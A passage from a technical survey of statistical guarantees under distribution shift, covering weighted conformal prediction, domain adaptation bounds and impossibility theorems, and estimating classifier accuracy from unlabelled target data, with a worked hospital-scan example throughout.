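4. Now let nearly every target outcome equal y, whatever the input. This is a blatant conditional shift, but by step 3 the test reports it with probability at most α. So y lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α.
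5. The method never sees target labels, so it returns the same sets whether the target outcomes are near y or not. The same argument applies to every other y.

The result holds even though the theorem assumes that the labels given the inputs don't change, because a covariate shift can look like such a change. Suppose that scans with and without disease differ in some intricate pattern in the last decimal places of their pixel values, and that nearly all the hospital's scans have the pattern that goes with disease. Labels given inputs are then the same everywhere and overlap holds, but nearly every scan at the hospital shows disease. A finite sample doesn't reveal the pattern, so the data look just as they would if it didn't exist.

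The method here has target inputs and the labelling rule is fixed, unlike in the earlier impossibility theorems. The guarantee still fails, because no method can learn an arbitrary function of a continuous input from a finite sample. The problem doesn't arise if w is known exactly, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem, or if the distribution of labels given inputs is known. It also doesn't arise if all that matters about a scan is which of two types it is, because the hospital can count the scans of each type to estimate w.

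Without such knowledge, developers can use the estimated ratio ŵ and accept some loss of coverage. Lei and Candès showed that average coverage then falls by at most half the mean of |ŵ − w| over source cases, when both ratios are scaled to have mean 1. If the developers estimate the weights as 0.67 and 4, as though type B made up 40% of the hospital's scans, this bound is 10 percentage points. Pournaderi extended the bound to individual calibration samples and showed that an error in the weights doesn't reduce coverage if it is unrelated to the scores. But the loss depends on the true w, so the developers can't calculate it from ŵ.

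### Two estimates that correct each other

One replacement for the lost guarantee is asymptotic validity, meaning that coverage approaches its target as the samples grow. The methods of Yang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues reach it by combining two ways of estimating a miss rate. The first weights the source misses by ŵ. The second trains a model m̂(x) of the probability that the set misses the label at input x, and averages it over the target inputs. The combined estimate is

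average of m̂(X) over target inputs + average of ŵ(X) · (miss − m̂(X)) over source cases,

where "miss" is 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the model's errors where labels exist to reveal them. If m is the true miss probability, a little algebra gives the remaining bias as

E_P[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂)].

The bias is zero if either estimate is right, a property called double robustness. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors.

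The same formula works for the classifier's own errors. With the mistaken weights of 0.67 and 4, weighting alone estimates the hospital's error at 9.2%. A model that correctly predicts a 2% error rate on type A but predicts 16% instead of 20% on type B gives an estimate of 9%. Combining the two gives 9% + 0.1 × 4 × 4% = 10.6%, much closer to the true 11%.

Yang and colleagues look for the cutoff at which the combined estimate of coverage reaches 1 − α. Coverage then approaches 1 − α if at least one of the two estimates becomes accurate, however slowly. They relate the problem to missing-data statistics, where covariate shift is the assumption that labels are "missing at random". They point out that nobody can test this assumption without making another assumption.

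Qiu and colleagues' method, PredSet-1Step, aims for a guarantee that may fail with some specified probability. It divides the data into parts, often five or ten, and estimates the miss rate in each part with models trained on the others. It then computes an upper confidence limit for each candidate cutoff from the estimate and its standard error. It chooses the smallest cutoff where the limit is below α and remains below α for every larger cutoff.

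These confidence limits assume that the bias is small compared with the sampling error, so it isn't enough for one estimate to be right. The product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The ratio must also be bounded. Under these conditions, the miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ minus a term that goes to zero.

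That term can go to zero very slowly. Its typical order is n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two models' errors. If each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), the term shrinks like n^(−1/12), and halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues expect the bound can be improved. They report that PredSet-1Step reached its target coverage in their experiments and on data about HIV risk in South Africa, where the source was urban and rural communities, the target was communities on the edges of towns, and HIV rates differed greatly between the two. The experiments are encouraging, but a hospital with a fixed number of scans has no proven figure for its own coverage.

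### Confidence intervals for the weights

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* keeps a finite-sample guarantee by making a stronger assumption about the ratio. The method takes a lower and an upper limit for the weight of each calibration case, rather than a single estimate. It then assumes the worst within these limits, giving a case its upper weight if the prediction set misses it and its lower weight if the set covers it. If the limits are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ_w, and the binomial bound after rejection sampling has failure probability δ_C, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ_C.

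For the two types of scan, the intervals can be computed from counts alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 source scans and 500 of 1,000 hospital scans are of type B. The 95% binomial intervals for type B's share are 8.2% to 12.0% in the source and 46.9% to 53.1% at the hospital, so the weight for type B is between 3.9 and 6.5. The worst combination of weights raises the classifier's estimated error at the hospital from 11% to about 16%. This figure does not allow for sampling error in the misreadings.

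For images, the method first trains a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs and sorts the inputs into ten bins by the classifier's output. It then counts the source and target inputs in each bin and computes binomial intervals as above. The counts give the average ratio in a bin, but the guarantee requires the ratio at each input, so the paper assumes that the two input distributions are smooth within a bin, to a degree set by a parameter E. This assumption rules out patterns like the one in the last decimal places, which is why the method doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. The experiments set E to 0.001, and the paper leaves a rigorous way of choosing E to future work. The guarantee therefore depends on a value that isn't derived from the data.

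Some experiments used photographs and drawings of 345 kinds of object in six visual styles. The source contained all six styles and the target contained one. Another experiment used the ImageNet photograph collection, which has 1,000 labels, as the source and the same collection with 13 kinds of artificial corruption as the target. The permitted miss rate was 10%, with a failure probability of one in 100,000. The table gives the average miss rate over 100 trials and the average number of labels per set.

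| Target | Shift ignored | Weighted conformal, estimated weights | Intervals for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 6 labels | 9.7%, 4 labels | 6.7%, 6 labels |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 labels | 11.6%, 19 labels | 7.8%, 40 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 labels | 11.4%, 165 labels | 7.8%, 216 labels |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7%, 9 labels | 11.1%, 67 labels | 6.1%, 36 labels |

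Weighting with a single estimate removed most of the excess misses on infographics but did not bring the miss rate down to 10%, even on average. Weighting with intervals brought it down to 10% on every target, but made the sets much larger for some. On infographics, where the classifier was wrong 71% of the time, a set contained 216 of the 345 labels and so excluded little.

The corrupted photographs also lack overlap with the original collection, since a corrupted image may never occur in it. The paper trains the network to represent both kinds of image alike and computes the weights from those representations. This can restore overlap, but the covariate shift assumption must then hold for the representations too, and it may fail if the network gives two images with different labels the same representation.

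### Matching averages on the region of overlap

Estimated ratios are least reliable where source inputs are scarce, because a small error in a probability near 1 greatly changes the odds. Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each calibration case without estimating the ratio at each input. It sets the weights, each between zero and a fixed maximum, so that the weighted source inputs have the same average features as the target inputs, for a very large collection of features defined by a function called a kernel. For the scans, with machine type as the only feature, it would choose weights that raise the share of type B to 50%.

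*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses these weights for conformal prediction and adds a way to exclude target inputs that the source can't represent. The method gives each target input a second weight between 0 and 1, and chooses both sets of weights together while retaining a required minimum share of target inputs. Most of the second weights end up near 0 or 1. The method drops the inputs with low values, then repeats the matching on the rest. Type C scans should be among those dropped, and the coverage result applies only to the inputs that remain.

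On tasks that involve predicting the properties of molecules, the method reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than 50% compared with existing approaches. Laghuvarapu and colleagues also prove a bound on that gap. One part depends on how well the averages match and on how smoothly the scores vary with the input, which nobody knows in practice. The other part is

(5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √n_eff.

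With an effective sample size of 360 and δ = 0.05, this second part is 33 percentage points. Reducing it to two points would require an effective sample size of about 97,000. The theorem therefore explains why balanced weights and close matching improve coverage, but it guarantees very little at ordinary sample sizes, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

### Label shift

Under label shift the weights depend on the label instead of the input, which makes them much easier to estimate when there are few possible labels. The developers need only a few proportions, each of which can be bounded with a binomial interval, whereas covariate shift requires a function over all possible images. Suppose 12% of source scans show disease, and the classifier predicts disease for 90% of those and 5% of the others. If these two rates are the same at the hospital and the classifier predicts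 disease for 22% of the hospital's scans, the share q with disease satisfies 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.22, so q is 20%. The weights are 20/12 = 1.67 for diseased scans and 80/88 = 0.91 for healthy ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas built conformal sets with weights of this kind in 2021. The calculation fails if the classifier predicts disease at the same rate for healthy and diseased scans, because q then drops out of the equation. It also gives the wrong weights if diseased scans at the hospital look different from those in the source, for example because the hospital's patients come in at an earlier stage.

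## Domain adaptation bounds and their unobservable term

The weighting methods need a density ratio at every input, which no one can learn for images from a finite sample. Developers who choose only among a limited family of classifiers may need less information, because two input distributions can differ in ways that do not affect any classifier in the family. Domain adaptation theory builds on this idea to study learners that receive labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. Its best-known result bounds target error by a sum of three terms. Developers can estimate two of them, but the third depends on the target labels.

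### Deriving the bound

Let H be a family of classifiers, such as all rules of the form "disease if the widest shadow on the scan exceeds t millimetres". The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in H achieves:

λ = min over g in H of [err_P(g) + err_Q(g)].

Call the classifier that achieves it g\*. Write P(g ≠ g′) for the probability that two classifiers give different answers on a source input, and Q(g ≠ g′) for the same probability on a target input. Let d be the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of classifiers in H. For any classifier f in H:

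1. If f errs on a target case, then either f disagrees with g\* or g\* errs as well. So err_Q(f) ≤ Q(f ≠ g\*) + err_Q(g\*).
2. By the definition of d, Q(f ≠ g\*) ≤ P(f ≠ g\*) + d.
3. If f and g\* disagree on a source case, at least one of them errs. So P(f ≠ g\*) ≤ err_P(f) + err_P(g\*).
4. Adding these up gives err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + d + λ.

Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement as the distance. The derivation assumes nothing about how P and Q are related, so the bound holds even under conditional shift. The bound is compatible with the impossibility of guarantees under arbitrary shift because λ can be large enough to make it trivial.

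Papers differ by a factor of two in how they write the middle term, and here d always means the version without the 2. HΔH is the collection of regions where two classifiers in H disagree. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines the HΔH-distance as 2d and puts half of it in the bound. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) leaves out both the 2 and the half, which gives the same bound. Other papers keep the 2 and omit the half, so their bound is valid but looser. The "discrepancy distance", another common name, equals d when the loss records only whether an answer is right or wrong.

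Two shadow-width rules with different cut-offs disagree on the scans whose widths lie between the two cut-offs. Suppose 29% of type A scans and 39% of type B scans have widths between 8 and 12 millimetres, and no other range of widths gives a larger difference between the types. This range then contains 30% of source scans and 34% of the hospital's scans, so d is 4 percentage points. The total variation distance is still 0.4, but most of that difference is irrelevant to rules that use only shadow width. If the developers' classifier is one of these rules, its target error is at most 3.8% + 4% + λ.

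### Two terms from data, one from belief

Source error comes from the calibration data, and the distance d comes from unlabelled inputs. Redko and colleagues describe how to compute d as a classification problem. The classifier uses the region in HΔH that best separates source inputs from target inputs, and d is one minus the sum of its error rates on the two groups. For the shadow widths, the best classifier labels scans between 8 and 12 millimetres "hospital". It is wrong for 66% of hospital scans and 30% of source scans, so d is one minus 96%, which is again 4%.

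Total variation has no such estimate, because no finite sample is large enough for arbitrary distributions. For d, the sample size depends on the VC dimension V of the family and not directly on the number of pixels. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the version of the bound in the survey adds

4 √((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

This allowance is generous. For the shadow-width rules, where V is 1, it is 55 percentage points at 95% confidence with 1,000 scans from each side, and about 7 points with 100,000.

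λ is different because it includes err_Q(g\*), the error of a classifier on target cases whose labels nobody has. The source data show only that λ is at least the lowest source error in H. The developers could bound it from above with their own classifier, whose errors of 3.8% and 11% put λ at no more than 14.8%. But 11% is the very figure that the bound was supposed to limit. A labelled sample from the hospital wouldn't rescue the bound as a certificate either, since the developers could use those labels to bound their classifier's target error directly.

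The bound is therefore useful to someone who has an independent reason to think λ is small. Suppose radiologists in both places use the same width rule and misclassify under 2% of scans in each. Then λ is below 4%, and the classifier's target error is below 11.8%. If the hospital has since changed its definition of disease, λ may be much larger, and nobody could detect this from the scans alone.

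A richer family usually contains a classifier that does well on both distributions, which lowers λ, but its classifiers also disagree on more regions, which raises d. If H included rules that depended on the type of machine, d could rise to 0.4. The bound would then be 43.8% + λ, which is worse than the plain total variation bound for the same change of mix.

### Odd and even points

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a learner cannot avoid either term in general, even under covariate shift and even if it uses the unlabelled target inputs to choose its classifier.

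Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0 to 11. The source distribution is uniform over the six odd numbers, and the target distribution is uniform over the six even ones. H consists of threshold rules, which output 1 for every input below some t and 0 for the rest. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and the counts of odd and even numbers in a run differ by at most one, so d is 1/6. With n odd and n even numbers, d is 1/n, which is 0.1% for 1,000 of each.

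Every source case has the label 0. The even points all have the label 0 in one possible target and the label 1 in the other. Both targets are covariate shifts, because P and Q share no inputs and so no input has two different labels.

A learner is given odd points labelled 0 and even points without labels. These data are the same for both targets, so it can't adapt its classifier to either. At each even point, the classifier's prediction is right for one target and wrong for the other. Its error rates on the two targets therefore add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

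Formally, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Each possible sample leads to an error of at least 1/2 under at least one of two labellings, so for at least one of these labellings, the samples that lead to such an error have a total probability of at least 1/2. The theorem applies to any family whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

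The two targets differ in λ. If all even points have the label 0, the rule that always predicts 0 makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is zero. If they all have the label 1, the best compromise is a threshold just above the input 0, which gets one even point right and the other n − 1 wrong, so λ is 1 − 1/n. In this second case, the classical bound is exact for the rule that always predicts 0, because its source error is zero, d and λ add up to 1, and its target error is also 1.

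Covariate shift can hold without restricting the target labels. Suppose the pixel values of every source scan add up to an odd number and those of every hospital scan to an even number, a difference no radiologist could see. No scan would then appear in both collections, so covariate shift would hold whatever the hospital's diagnoses were.

### Reweighting that rescues and reweighting that ruins

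Ben-David and colleagues also examine learners that fit a classifier to the reweighted source cases. They give two problems where the data are identical but the reweighting has opposite results.

In both, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 are labelled 0, and the rest are labelled 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The family again consists of threshold rules. On the source, the best threshold is 0.7, which errs only on inputs above 0.9. After reweighting, only those inputs count. They are all labelled 1, so the best threshold is 1.

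| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error of the best source rule | 100% | 0% |
| Target error after reweighting | 0% | 100% |
| d | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | 20% | 10% |

Reweighting reduces d from 0.9 to zero in both problems. It also reduces λ from 20% to zero in the first problem, but raises it to 100% in the second, because the weighted source cases and the target cases now have the same inputs and opposite labels. Stavropoulos (2026) warns more generally in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a learner that chooses weights to minimise source error plus distance can increase λ by an arbitrary amount without any sign of it in the data.

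Methods that learn a representation instead of weights carry the same risk. Suppose half the scans show disease at both the source and the hospital, and a network represents the hospital's diseased scans exactly as it represents healthy source scans, and its healthy scans exactly as it represents diseased source scans. The two sets of representations match, so d is zero, but a classifier that makes no errors on the source misreads every scan at the hospital.

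The second problem in the table is not a covariate shift, since inputs between 0.9 and 1 have opposite labels in the source and target. To repair this, Ben-David and colleagues replace the inputs in that range with finely spaced points and assign the odd-numbered ones to the source and the even-numbered ones to the target. Both problems are then covariate shifts, with the same data and nearly the same d and λ as before. Any learner's errors on the two targets again add up to 1. Narrowing the top range brings λ arbitrarily close to zero, while d approaches 1. So neither a small d nor a small λ is enough on its own.

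If both are small, the classical bound applies, and a learner can succeed by fitting the source data and ignoring the target inputs. Assuming covariate shift adds nothing in that case, and if either condition fails, the assumption can't replace it. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". In the slides, Ben-David remarks that bounds of this kind indicate when domain adaptation is not needed.

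### Overlap and repeated visits

These theorems are consistent with the earlier result that weighting by the density ratio gives the correct target error under covariate shift, because that result requires overlap and the interleaved points have none. At every even point the source probability is zero and the ratio is infinite. The reweighting in the example matches the two distributions on intervals, which is all that threshold rules can distinguish, so it uses each odd point in place of its even neighbours. The covariate shift assumption does not justify this substitution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete coverage of the target as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

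Restoring strict overlap is easy but changes little. If the source produces an even point, with its correct label, once in a million cases, then every target input is possible under P. Someone who knew the ratio would put all the weight on those rare cases, and with enough of them the weighted estimate would be accurate. But a sample of 1,000 source cases has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. Without one, the weighted conformal method returns every label, so its guarantee holds only trivially.

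Ben-David and colleagues point out that if the domain is much larger than the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both the source and the target sample, so any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. They conclude that covariate shift cannot guarantee success unless inputs are "visited several times". The two types of scan easily meet this condition.

### How many target inputs a learner needs

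The interleaved points are an extreme case, and they leave open whether a strong form of overlap would remove the problem. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) considers covariate shifts in which no input is more than twice as common under Q as under P.

With that limit, target error is at most twice source error. If H contains a perfect classifier for the source, a learner can use ordinary methods, without any target inputs, to find a rule with 1% source error, and its target error will be at most 2%. The problem is difficult when H contains a perfect classifier for the target but none for the source. The learner must then determine which source errors matter, and this depends on where the target inputs are.

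Let |X| be the number of possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner proved that there is a family with a VC dimension of only 1 for which no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

cases. This holds whenever ε + δ is below one half. For ε = δ = 0.05 and 10,000 distinguishable inputs, the minimum is about 90 cases. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, it is about 10¹⁵. The square root also appears in the birthday problem: if inputs are evenly spread, a sample much smaller than √|X| probably doesn't contain any input twice.

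Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which a learner can succeed with almost as few cases as this minimum. Most of those cases can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner then needs only as many labelled source cases as the VC dimension ordinarily requires. This is a proven benefit of unlabelled target data, although collecting 10¹⁵ images is infeasible with or without labels.

"Proper" learning, where the learner must return a classifier from a fixed family, can succeed with a handful of target inputs but fail with none. A fixed family may be required, perhaps because the buyer wants a simple rule that staff can check. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that every proper learner needs data from the target distribution, even under strong assumptions about the shift. The construction used in the proof, as Redko and colleagues present it, needs only three inputs.

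Suppose diseased tissue looks either very dark or very bright, and healthy tissue is in between. A third of source scans are dark, a third medium and a third bright. Half of the hospital's scans are medium, and the other half are either all dark or all bright. The buyer insists on a single cut-off for brightness. Each kind of hospital has a cut-off that classifies all its scans correctly, but no single cut-off is right on all three groups. A learner without target inputs therefore has to misclassify one group, and its rule will be wrong on half of all scans at at least one of the two possible hospitals. More source data won't help, even though no scan is more than 1.5 times as common at the hospital as in the source. Ten unlabelled scans from the hospital would show which kind it is unless all ten were medium, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

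The slides' general procedure for such cases is to learn any accurate labelling rule from the source, however complicated, use it to label the target inputs, and then fit the simple rule to those labels. In the brightness example, the complicated rule is "disease if dark or bright".

### When a large distance does no harm

The impossibility theorems depend on labels that may change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Ben-David's slides include a guarantee that assumes a limit on how often such changes occur. It applies to the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the closest source case. It also assumes covariate shift and a limit on how much more common any small region is under Q than under P. Expected target error is then at most the sum of twice the lowest possible error, an allowance for abrupt label changes, and a term that shrinks like m^(−1/(k+1))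 for m source cases with k measurements each.

That last term shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. With five measurements per example, halving it takes 64 times as much data, and with 20 it takes about two million times as much. Raw images have far more measurements than that, so the theorem gives no usable number for them.

With smooth labels, d can also be a poor measure of how hard adaptation is. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) gives the example of source inputs spread evenly through a cube and target inputs confined to a flat slice of it. Two parallel linear classifiers, one on each side of the slice, disagree on a thin slab that contains every target input and hardly any source inputs, so d is close to 1 and the classical bound is trivial. Yet a nearest-neighbour method can learn from the source cases near each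 target input.

They measure the difficulty with a "transfer exponent" γ, which describes how quickly source cases become scarce relative to target cases as the neighbourhood around a target input shrinks. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0, the slice in the cube gives γ = 1, and a target with inputs outside the source's range gives γ = ∞. Unlike d, the exponent depends on the direction of the shift. Learning on the cube and deploying on the slice is feasible, but learning on the slice and deploying on the cube leaves most of the cube without source cases nearby.

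Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bounds on error hold even for a learner with unlimited unlabelled data from both distributions, so in their setting more unlabelled target data can't compensate for a shortage of relevant labels.

### A bound without the source-error term

Since λ already includes the source error of g\*, one may ask whether the bound needs a separate term for the source error of the classifier in use. Stavropoulos proved that it doesn't, provided the learner aims for a different objective. The "shift multiaccuracy error" of a predictor h is

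SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [Q(h ≠ f) − err_P(f)].

It is small if, for every classifier f in the family, h disagrees with f on target inputs hardly more often than f errs on source cases. Source labels and target inputs are enough to estimate both quantities. The link to target error takes two steps:

1. If h errs on a target case, then either g\* errs too or h disagrees with g\*. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(g\*) + Q(h ≠ g\*).
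2. By the definition of SMAE, Q(h ≠ g\*) ≤ err_P(g\*) + SMAE(h). So err_Q(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

To make SMAE small, the learner first works on the source alone. It looks for a predictor that satisfies the same condition with P in place of Q, a property known from research on algorithmic fairness as multiaccuracy. Standard algorithms can find one by repeatedly calling an ordinary learner for H. The result is usually a randomised predictor, which draws one of several classifiers for each answer. Moving from P to Q adds at most a distance term like d, calculated for disagreements between h and the classifiers in H. Altogether,

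err_Q(h) ≤ λ + distance + a small training error.

With λ at 4% and a distance of 4 points, the limit for the shadow-width rules would fall from 11.8% to about 8%. The 8% limit applies to a newly trained predictor, because the developers' existing classifier might not be multiaccurate.

The gain is easiest to see when there is no shift. If the best classifier in H errs on 5% of cases, λ is 10%. The classical bound for that classifier is then 15%, and Stavropoulos's bound for a multiaccurate predictor is about 10%. An older variant in the survey by Redko and colleagues gives 5% here. It replaces λ with the target error of the best target classifier plus the rate at which the best source and best target classifiers disagree on source inputs. Both quantities depend on target labels, so this variant also has an unobservable term.

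The example of the odd and even points shows why the bound needs λ. For the rule that always answers 0, SMAE is 1/n under both labellings of the target, because the definition of SMAE doesn't involve target labels. The rule's target error is zero under one labelling and 100% under the other, and λ is the only term in the bound that differs. Stavropoulos also notes that estimating the distance can be computationally intractable even for simple families. One response, used in TDS learning, is to let the learner reject the whole target sample when it can't certify the distance. Stavropoulos proposes SMAE as the new standard for TDS learning.

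### Invariance instead of distance

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, start from the observation that many models do well on targets far from their training data, where distance-based bounds promise almost nothing. They drop the distance and assume that some set of features connects the two distributions. The learner has a collection of candidate feature maps, each of which turns an input into a shorter description. At least one of them must have three properties:

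- It keeps all the information needed to classify source cases as well as possible, and keeps the classes clearly apart.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same best label.

If the learner knew which map this was, it could apply a nearest-neighbour method to the features. With enough source data, its target error would come close to the lowest possible, even if no target input could ever occur under P. Usually the learner doesn't know the map, and the data it needs depend on which property rules out the bad maps.

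Suppose the scans could be diagnosed from either the shape of the shadow or the overall brightness of the image, and shape is the right feature. If brightness predicts disease badly in the source, source labels are enough to reject it. If brightness predicts disease well in the source but the hospital's images are all far brighter than any source image, unlabelled scans are enough to reject it, because they show that the hospital's scans are far from the source scans in brightness. In the third case, both features predict disease in the source and the hospital's scans fall within the source's range on both, but the two features imply different diagnoses for those scans. No amount of source data or unlabelled scans can then show which feature is right.

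Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient, in a worst-case sense. If some map passes every test the available data allow but lacks the third property, any learner that uses only those data will fail on some problem that also satisfies the assumption. With unlabelled target inputs, the proof keeps the target inputs and the source fixed and changes only the target labels, as in the example of the odd and even points.

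Like a small λ, the third property is therefore an assumption that the guarantee depends on and that unlabelled data can't confirm. Assuming invariance has an advantage when developers know more about which features matter than about how far apart two populations are. But the guarantees apply only to sufficiently large samples, and the theorems don't say how large, so a developer can't use them to set a limit such as "at most 5%".

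When target labels are necessary, the learner needs them only to choose a map, which can take far fewer labels than training a classifier from scratch. To get within ε of the lowest possible target error, the learner needs a number of target labels that grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to the complexity of the collection of maps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each map selects K of D available measurements, that complexity is at most K log D. For a fixed K, increasing D from 10 to 1,000 only triples this bound.

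## Estimating target accuracy from unlabelled inputs

A hospital that has bought a classifier wants to know how often it will be right on the hospital's own scans, and it has thousands of these scans without diagnoses. Many methods estimate accuracy from such data. No method can work for every shift, but there is an exact condition for when accuracy can be determined from unlabelled inputs.

### When the inputs determine accuracy

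Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assume that the source distribution P(x, y) and the target input distribution Q(x) are known exactly. Their Proposition 1 is that these distributions determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one distribution of target labels given inputs, Q(y | x).

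One direction is immediate, since Q(x) and Q(y | x) together give the whole target distribution, and anyone can then calculate any classifier's error. The other direction takes four steps, here with two labels, 0 and 1:

1. Suppose that Q₁(y | x) and Q₂(y | x) both fit the data and the assumptions, and that they differ on inputs with positive probability under Q.
2. Let f answer 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under Q₁ than under Q₂, and answer 1 wherever it is less likely.
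3. At each of these inputs, f is more likely to err under Q₁. At all other inputs, its chance of error is the same under both.
4. So f has a higher target error under Q₁, although the data are identical. No calculation from the data can return both values.

The hospital's new definition of disease is such a case. Relabelling the 5% of scans with only minor findings would raise the classifier's error from 11% to 16% without changing any scan.

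The proposition concerns arbitrary classifiers, but the accuracy of a particular classifier can be easier to estimate. For example, the error rate of a classifier that always answers "no disease" equals the frequency of disease, so we can calculate it from that frequency without knowing which patients are ill.

### The same data with two error rates

Covariate shift with overlap meets the condition, and so does label shift if the classes look different enough. But Garg and colleagues use an example with two bell curves to show that someone who knows that one of these shifts has occurred, but not which, still can't work out the target error.

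Suppose a blood test gives each patient a number. In the source, 80% of patients are healthy, and the numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean −1 for healthy patients and +1 for diseased patients. The best cut-off there is 0.69, which misclassifies 11.2% of patients. At the target, the numbers follow a mixture of the same two distributions, with 20% weight on the first and 80% on the second.

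Under label shift, 80% of target patients have the disease. The classifier misses 38% of them and misreads 4.5% of the healthy ones, so its error is

0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 4.5% = 31.3%.

Under covariate shift, patients with a given test result are as likely to have the disease as in the source. Only 49% of target patients then have the disease, and the error is 18.9%. Unlabelled test results, however many, would be consistent with both error rates. Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because both are 15.9% when the classes are equally common in the source and the cut-off is 0.

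*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a failed database join records active users as inactive. Weighting by the density ratio assumes that people listen less. Another method, optimal transport, assumes that the records are wrong, so it moves the recorded features and keeps the labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

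| What changed | Assume no change | Density-ratio weights | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well under the change it assumes but did worse than no correction under the other. When both changes occurred, neither method did better than no correction.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

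Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). ATC uses either the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, or a related score based on all the probabilities.

1. Count the classifier's errors on the labelled source data. Here there are 38 in 1,000.
2. Choose a threshold t so that exactly 38 of the 1,000 source scans have confidence below t.
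3. Report the share of target scans with confidence below t as the estimated target error.

The classifier will misread some scans above the threshold and correctly read some below it. The estimate is right as long as these two groups are the same size. Step 2 makes them the same size on the source data, but nothing ensures that they are the same size on the target data.

If 2% of type A scans and 20% of type B scans fall below the threshold, ATC gives the correct error estimate of 11% for the hospital. If the classifier is instead equally confident on both types, so that 3.8% of each falls below, ATC fits the source data just as well but estimates 3.8% for the hospital. The new definition of disease would also leave the estimate unchanged, because it doesn't affect confidence.

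Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is accurate in a simple model where the classifier relies partly on a misleading feature. The feature usually matches the label, all the errors fall in the group where it doesn't, and only the size of that group changes. If the inputs within each class also move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

In their experiments, ATC was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On new versions of the ImageNet photograph collection, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, against 6.0 for the classifier's average confidence. The errors were much larger when familiar categories contained unfamiliar subtypes, as when a "dog" class consists of breeds absent from training. On a benchmark of living things, ATC was off by 11.4 points with unfamiliar subtypes, compared with 4.2 with familiar ones.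 On a benchmark of objects with unfamiliar subtypes, it was off by 18.3 points. It still beat the other methods there, but an estimate that inaccurate is of little use to a hospital.

Thresholds can fail to transfer in current models too. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of video-language models to predict whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 13.8% with the original threshold and 86.8% with one chosen using target labels. One standard label-free correction estimates label frequencies from the share of inputs the probe classifies as positive, but that share depends on the threshold that failed to transfer.

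### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper bound on error instead of a best guess. They start from the idea behind domain adaptation bounds, but apply it to a single classifier f. For any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, g) = Q(f ≠ g) − P(f ≠ g),

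the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs minus the rate on source inputs. Suppose one rule y\* gives the correct label in both places. A classifier's error is its disagreement with y\*, so

err_Q(f) = err_P(f) + Δ(f, y\*).

Nobody can compute the last term, because y\* is unknown on target inputs. The method replaces y\* with a critic, a second classifier g that it trains to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with f on target inputs. If Δ(f, y\*) ≤ Δ(f, g), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

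err_Q(f) ≤ source error + Δ(f, g) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)),

where the first two terms are measured on n_P source cases and n_Q target inputs. With 1,000 of each and δ = 0.05, the square root is 8.7 percentage points.

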